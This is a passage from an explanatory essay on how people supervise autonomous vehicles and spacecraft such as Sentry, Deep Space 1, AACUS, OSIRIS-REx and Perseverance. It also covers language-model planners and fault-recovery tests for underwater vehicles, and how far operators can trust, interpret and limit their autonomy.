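Kaeli illustrates this with 2,800 images from a 2003 survey off Massachusetts, which software summarised as five groups, each with an example image. Three bits are enough to identify an image's group, so the groups of all 2,800 images would fit into 17 of Sentry's 64-byte messages, not counting the images' positions. Sending the five example images would take much longer.

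The vehicle can also look for things that stand out from their surroundings. In sonar images from the search for Air France flight 447, this method picked out the wreckage and many rock formations. Kaeli suggests letting a vehicle revisit a fixed number of such anomalies on each survey line. The watchstander would then know roughly how many detours to expect and could track the vehicle more easily.

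These examples use data that vehicles had already collected, and Kaeli doesn't measure whether the methods change anyone's trust. A label could even make an operator's trust less well calibrated. If the software had grouped images by brightness and the five examples happened to show bright sand and dark rock, the operator would label the groups "sandy" and "rocky." The vehicle would then report dark sand as rock, and the operator would trust the vehicle more than before.

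### Four tones from Deep Space 1

Supervisors also need to know when to look at the data. NASA used Deep Space 1, the spacecraft that had carried Remote Agent, to test a way of telling them. Onboard software assessed the spacecraft's condition and sent one of four radio tones to Earth. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, explains what each tone meant.

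| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No need to send engineering data | Everything works as expected |
| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself to clear an error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time | The memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | People must act immediately | A critical part has failed |
| No tone | Unknown | The antenna does not point at Earth, or a fault prevents transmission |

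A small antenna can detect a tone even when the signal is too weak to carry ordinary telemetry. The spacecraft was to send its tone for 30 to 60 minutes a day. If the tone indicated that contact was needed, a larger antenna would collect a summary of what had happened, with the most important data first.

The tones could be especially useful for a spacecraft with an ion engine, which needs to thrust for much of its journey. The team expected to reduce full contact with Deep Space 1 to once a week. If a fault shut down the engine just after a contact, they might not know for a week, and the mission could tolerate losing only a few weeks of thrust. A regular tone could alert them within a few days.

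The team could also change which events triggered which tone by editing a table on the spacecraft. Sherwood and colleagues explain that an unexpected device reset might count as urgent early in a mission, when nobody understands its consequences, but only as interesting later. Such a change would, in effect, reflect a change in the team's trust.

*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, reports three tests in April 1999. In each test, the spacecraft sent a tone that the engineer on the ground did not know in advance, and the detection system identified it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory declared the technology validated that July. The tests showed that the tones could reach Earth, but because the team had commanded the tones, the tests didn't show how reliably the software would choose the right one when something really went wrong.

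Choosing the alarm limits was harder. Temperatures fell below their limits as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun. Its regular turns to take navigation pictures also pushed temperature and power readings outside their normal ranges, as the engineers had expected. The onboard software checked the sensors every second, so it detected brief changes that had never appeared in the data sent to Earth. The team adjusted the limits several times and changed the software to count the navigation turns as manoeuvres, so that the limits for ordinary cruising no longer applied to them.

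False alarms like these can destroy trust in a monitoring system. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which pilots turned off critical alarm systems that gave too many false alarms. Ho and colleagues describe naval sonar operators who reacted the same way to software for spotting mines, which they regarded as more of a burden than a help.

A tone would suit a dive such as Sentry's below 5,000 metres, when no text messages reached the ship. Four tones carry only two bits of information, which is enough to tell a watchstander how urgently to act but would not reveal many mistaken decisions. For example, a vehicle that turned southwest because its plume model was wrong would still send the nominal tone, since its sensors and motors would be within their limits.

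## How much freedom to give the vehicle

Engineers can also reduce opacity by giving the vehicle fewer choices. If it can only follow its script or return, a sudden turn southwest almost certainly means that something is wrong. But it also can't leave its route to investigate a vent.

### Mindell's case for limits

David Mindell, the historian who recorded Kinsey's doubts, thinks that experience supports limiting autonomy. In a 2015 talk at Google, he said that people had repeatedly "reined in the autonomy" as systems moved from the laboratory to the field. The engineers of the Apollo computer first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The astronauts ended up with many controls, and Neil Armstrong used them to take over part of the first landing.

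Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that full autonomy assumes engineers completely understand the task and the environment before the trip begins. In practice, people at the scene notice things that nobody foresaw. Mindell also argues that "no amount of good interface" will fix a badly conceived system that behaves unpredictably, so engineers have to make its core understandable from the start.

On a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully autonomous), Mindell's ideal is a "perfect five," a system whose autonomy people can raise or lower as conditions change, rather than one that only follows a script.

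Engineers' limited foresight is a serious problem for scripts as well as for autonomy. The engineers of the first Hakuto-R lander had not allowed for a cliff on its route, and the lander crashed. A script also depends on what people assumed before the dive. Limited foresight is therefore a reason to use new information during the mission, and underwater the vehicle often has more of that information than the ship does.

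The historical evidence is harder to judge. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that human judgement tempered autonomy in all of the 30 to 40 examples in *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Many of them come from fields such as aviation, where people are aboard the vehicle or in contact with it. No vehicle has yet swum beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, so we can't tell from history how much freedom one would need there. The trend has also not always been towards human control. Castano and colleagues report that autonomy has already significantly extended what Mars rovers can do, including long drives and observations of new targets.

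Mindell's claim about interfaces is too broad, since a short message can explain even a turn that nobody could have predicted. The claim fits better where a choice depends on too many details for a short message to explain.

### The case for deciding on board

Preston and colleagues argue that preset paths often produce few measurements of a changing target and can miss a short-lived one entirely. They add that nearly two-thirds of the hydrothermal vents thought to exist remain undiscovered. Expeditions are expensive, so unproductive dives waste money. Thierauf (2025), in *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy*, notes that if Sentry is ahead of schedule and its sensors pick up signs of a plume, its standard software doesn't let it spend an hour investigating. Scientists therefore have to budget for several exploratory dives, whereas a more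 adaptable vehicle might find and study a target on the same dive.

Distance strengthens the case for giving a vehicle more freedom. A radio signal takes about four hours to travel between Earth and Neptune, so the probe that Castano and colleagues propose would have passed Triton before it could get an answer from Earth about an erupting plume. WHOI expects that a vehicle exploring Europa would have no contact with people.

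The argument about missed events shows that missions should adapt, but people can make some of the changes. They redirected Sentry during its 2023 survey, and in the Guaymas Basin they used PHUMES's forecasts to scale survey patterns between dives. The argument about distance is harder to answer. It shows that a remote vehicle must choose for itself, but not that it will choose well. A poor plume detector could waste a flyby that nobody can repeat.

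Both arguments assume that software can recognise an event worth following, but the software's model may be wrong. Preston and colleagues think that building trust depends largely on whether scientists and operators can interpret a vehicle's plans, a view close to Mindell's.

### When asking is worth the wait

Much of the disagreement depends on how long an answer takes and what could be lost during the delay. Suppose a vehicle detects what may be a short-lived plume. It can go at once, or request a decision from people on the ship and continue its survey while it waits. Let *q* be the probability that the plume is real, *V* the value of reaching it in time, and *C* the value lost by making the detour.

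An answer takes a time *D*. If such plumes last for an average time *τ*, and are equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that a real one is still there after the wait is *e*^(−*D*/*τ*). Assume, generously, that people reject every false alarm and approve every real plume. The expected values are then

going at once: *qV* − *C*

asking first: *q*(*Ve*^(−*D*/*τ*) − *C*)

Asking is better when the detours it saves are worth more than the plumes it loses:

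(1 − *q*)*C* > *qV*(1 − *e*^(−*D*/*τ*))

If *q* is 0.5, a detour costs $20,000, a discovery is worth $100,000 and plumes last four hours on average, asking is better when the answer comes within about 54 minutes. If the discovery is worth $1 million, the limit falls to about five minutes. An acoustic exchange with a nearby ship could easily take less than 54 minutes, and perhaps less than five. An exchange with Neptune takes more than eight hours, which is too long in both cases.

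A vehicle can receive new orders over a very poor link. The underwater vehicle in *NemeSys* accepts changes to its mission in 100-bit commands, each less than a fifth the size of one of Sentry's 64-byte messages. Sending supervisors enough data to choose well is harder. If they can't tell a real plume from a false alarm, asking them prevents fewer wasted detours, so waiting for their answer is less worthwhile.

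The formula assumes that people can't decide until the vehicle asks. If they can list the possible situations beforehand, they can decide what the vehicle should do in each one, and it doesn't have to wait for an answer. This is possible only for some missions, so engineers have tried several ways of limiting a vehicle's freedom.

### A helicopter with a few simple states

Mindell helped develop one of these designs, the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), at Aurora Flight Sciences. AACUS turned a full-size helicopter into an autonomous one that could deliver supplies to troops. The US Office of Naval Research required that a Marine on the ground who was not a pilot be able to work with it after 15 minutes of training.

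The developers asked Marines how they would feel about a helicopter that found its own landing zone. The Marines were horrified by the idea of a ten-tonne aircraft bearing down on them when they couldn't tell what it was going to do. The helicopter might also choose a landing zone that the person on the ground considered unacceptable, and there would be about a minute to resolve the conflict.

The developers therefore built the software around a small number of simple states. The person on the ground could give only a few commands, such as go away, abort, circle for a while or choose another zone. Complex algorithms ran within each state, for example to scan the ground with a laser. The developers generated both the operator's display and the mission-management program from the same state diagram. This should make it harder for the display to show one state while the helicopter is in another,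 the kind of mismatch that Degani and Heymann's test detects.

Aerospace America reports that in the last of a series of demonstrations, at Quantico, Virginia, a Marine with 15 minutes of training controlled the helicopter from a tablet without incident. A safety pilot was on board. According to *Autonomy Experimentation in an Operationally Relevant Scenario* (2019), the aircraft then took part in a Marine Corps logistics experiment.

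This design lets people see what the helicopter is doing and what it may do next, but not why its algorithms select one landing zone over another. The tradeoff is that the helicopter can respond only in ways that its states provide for. An underwater vehicle could have similar states, such as surveying, following a plume and returning. But a watchstander who learns that the vehicle is following a plume can't see whether there is one, whereas the Marine could look at the landing zone and reject it.

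### Asking permission

A vehicle can also propose a detour and stay on its planned course unless people approve, as Sentry did in 2009. This makes unplanned turns much easier to interpret, because the ship receives the reason before the vehicle turns. If the vehicle leaves its course without approval, the watchstander has good grounds to suspect a fault. But if the ship approves a detour and the vehicle stays on its planned course, it may have a fault or may never have received the approval.

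A vehicle that must ask before making a detour misses any event that ends before the answer comes. If the link fails completely, it can only follow its script, although that is when advocates of onboard decisions most want it to adapt. Engineers could instead let the vehicle make its detour unless somebody objects. It would then catch more short-lived events, but a turn during a loss of contact would be as ambiguous as the one Kinsey described. WHOI reports that its scientists meant to work towards a Sentry that could proceed without asking.

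### Branches approved in advance

When NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, a signal took about 18 minutes to reach Earth, so the spacecraft could not wait for approval from Earth. According to the mission's timeline, OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), the spacecraft was to decide whether to continue or back away when it was five metres above the surface, about a minute before contact.

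The team had already set how the spacecraft would decide whether to continue its descent. According to NASA, it compared images taken on the way down with a stored catalogue of boulders and craters to predict where it would touch down. It also carried a hazard map the team had made on Earth. If the predicted point was in a hazardous area, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave.

*OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) describes how the team drew this map. They marked areas where the spacecraft might tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and then hit a boulder as it backed away. They ruled out places where the chance of damage was above 0.5 percent. The team could make the spacecraft more or less cautious by changing that limit.

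They also estimated how often the rule would stop a descent. The chance was just under 8 percent at a site called Nightingale and about a tenth of that at one called Osprey. Most members of the planning board still preferred Nightingale because it seemed to have more of the fine material that the spacecraft could collect, and the mission's leaders agreed. If the spacecraft had backed away, they would have known which rule it was following and that there had been a real possibility of its doing so.

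Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* that the spacecraft touched down within a metre of its target. It brought home 121.6 grams of material, about twice the required amount. The accurate landing is good evidence for the navigation system but weaker evidence for the abort rule, which the descent never triggered. The rule also depended on an accurate position and map. An error in either could have caused a needless abort or a dangerous landing, much as Hakuto-R acted on a false altitude.

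A team can approve branches like these only if it knows enough about the place. Before launch, measurements of how quickly Bennu heated and cooled had suggested large areas of fine material, like a beach. The spacecraft found boulders everywhere. Engineers had designed it to land within 25 metres of a target, but the largest hazard-free areas were only 4 metres in radius. The team added the abort rule in a software update after studying the surface in detail. Burns and Lauretta write that the mission's leaders never expected to foresee every major decision. A team has much less opportunity to revise the rules of a vehicle looking for an unknown vent on a single expedition.

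Castano and colleagues propose a looser form of advance approval for their Neptune probe. Scientists could give it more goals than it has time for, ranked by priority. The simulations that help operators interpret telemetry would also show the team any undesirable outcomes beforehand, so it could adjust the goals. The team would approve a range of outcomes rather than a single one. This leaves the probe freer to respond to what it finds, but the team can check only the situations the simulations include.

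### The AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that a generative AI model had planned. NASA calls these the first drives on another world planned by AI. The model, Anthropic's Claude, ran on Earth. It analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set the rover's waypoints.

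NASA's report describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners." It also says that before sending the drive commands, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a larger human role. In that account, the laboratory's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. They then reviewed its plans, and the rover's drivers made minor changes.

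One of these changes concerned a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ripples were clearer in pictures taken from the ground, which the model did not have, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. This is hard to reconcile with NASA's statement that the model used the same imagery as human planners. It also supports Mindell's point that people may have context the software lacks.

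The rover itself had no more freedom than before. It followed the waypoints it was sent, and its existing navigation software steered it around obstacles between them. A planner's opacity does less harm when people can inspect the plan first. Here the supervisors had the whole plan before the rover moved, so they could check whether the route was safe without knowing why the model had chosen it.

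Checking a route takes less time than planning one by hand, and Anthropic reports that the engineers expect to halve their planning time. As the model's maker, the company has an interest in the result, and two drives are too few to show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake. NASA's managers also hope to put such systems on board rovers and helicopters, where people could not review each plan before the vehicle used it.

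### New goals for Sentry

Sentry's engineers are developing software that accepts goals as well as scripts. Thierauf describes the limits of the old mission controller, which has run more than 700 dives. Operators can change the vehicle's speed or altitude by acoustic command, and experts have found ways around some other restrictions, but they can't simply add a new survey area or a zone to avoid. They also can't query the controller about why it did something.

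Engineers give the new software, DINOS-R, a goal, such as surveying zone A and returning to the surface. It keeps a list of behaviours, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it should have, and puts them in an order that achieves the goal. It also compares each behaviour's expected effects with the sensor readings. If Sentry has finished going to a waypoint but its navigation data place it elsewhere, the mismatch is a sign of trouble.

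The team tried DINOS-R on Sentry's dive 768 in March 2025. The software correctly determined that the vehicle had to descend, calibrate its instruments, survey and ascend, and it generated a path covering the whole survey area. For safety and predictability, the team replaced that path with one from an earlier dive. They also removed a calibration step that this dive didn't need.

About 30 minutes before the survey was due to end, the team sent an acoustic command that changed Sentry's goal to being ready for recovery. DINOS-R produced a new sequence of actions, starting with dropping the weights, and Sentry came up safely. The dive showed that people could change Sentry's goal during a mission and leave the software to work out the steps. It didn't test how well the software chooses a route, because Sentry never followed the one the software had generated.

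Named steps such as "survey zone A" are easier to understand than a list of coordinates. Thierauf's team also plans to enforce rules that hold whatever the vehicle decides, such as never entering a certain zone. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, that rule is □¬*z*, where *z* means "the vehicle is in the zone," ¬ means "not" and □ means "at every moment."

Rules like this limit the vehicle without anyone having to list every possible route. But the software can apply them only to the vehicle's estimated position. Sentry's estimate may be wrong by hundreds of metres before a watchstander corrects it, so the vehicle could enter a forbidden zone while its software showed it outside. Engineers would have to enlarge the zone to allow for that error.

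### Language models and their checks

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models plan an underwater mission. The models use stored facts about what the vehicle can do and what each task requires. An operator can revise the plan, then approve or edit each action before the vehicle carries it out.

The system was tested only in simulation. The best model, GPT-OSS, produced a workable plan in all five attempts at a simple inspection. When the mission also involved testing anodes, metal parts that protect a structure from corrosion, it succeeded in two of five attempts. It then carried out one of its inspection plans without needing correction, but nothing went wrong during that mission. Another model, Qwen2.5, needed an average of 3.4 corrections from the operator.

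Requiring people to approve every action shows them the vehicle's next step and gives them a chance to stop it. But the simulated vehicle was a type that is normally connected to the ship by cable. On Sentry, each approval would require an acoustic exchange, and the vehicle might spend much of its dive waiting.

*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) describes a design that uses a language model only after conventional software has detected a problem. The model diagnoses the problem and writes a new mission file, which a separate program checks before the vehicle uses it. The vehicle doesn't need a reply from the ship, so the design could work under ice.

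In 480 simulated trials, a weight inside the vehicle shifted forward and pushed its nose down. The right choice was to continue after a small shift, when the vehicle could still control its depth, and to abort after a large one, when it could not. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, with each figure based on 30 trials.

| Model | Small shift, level flight | Small shift, descent | Large shift, level flight | Large shift, descent |
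|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| Nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was the best overall, but it usually continued when a large shift occurred during a descent. A descending vehicle is supposed to point its nose down, which partly hides the fault. The other three models are small enough to run locally, which would be necessary on a vehicle out of contact. Gemma 4 aborted every time, so it was right in half the trials. Nemotron was the best of the three at diagnosing the fault, yet its decisions were right slightly less than half the time. A plausible diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model's decision is right.

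The checking program could not prevent these errors, because an instruction to continue can be valid and still be wrong. A fixed rule to abort whenever the elevator, the fin that controls pitch, stayed at its 30-degree limit might have worked better, since only the large shift held it there. But Halba and colleagues want the language model to handle unforeseen faults, and there may be no such rule for some of those.
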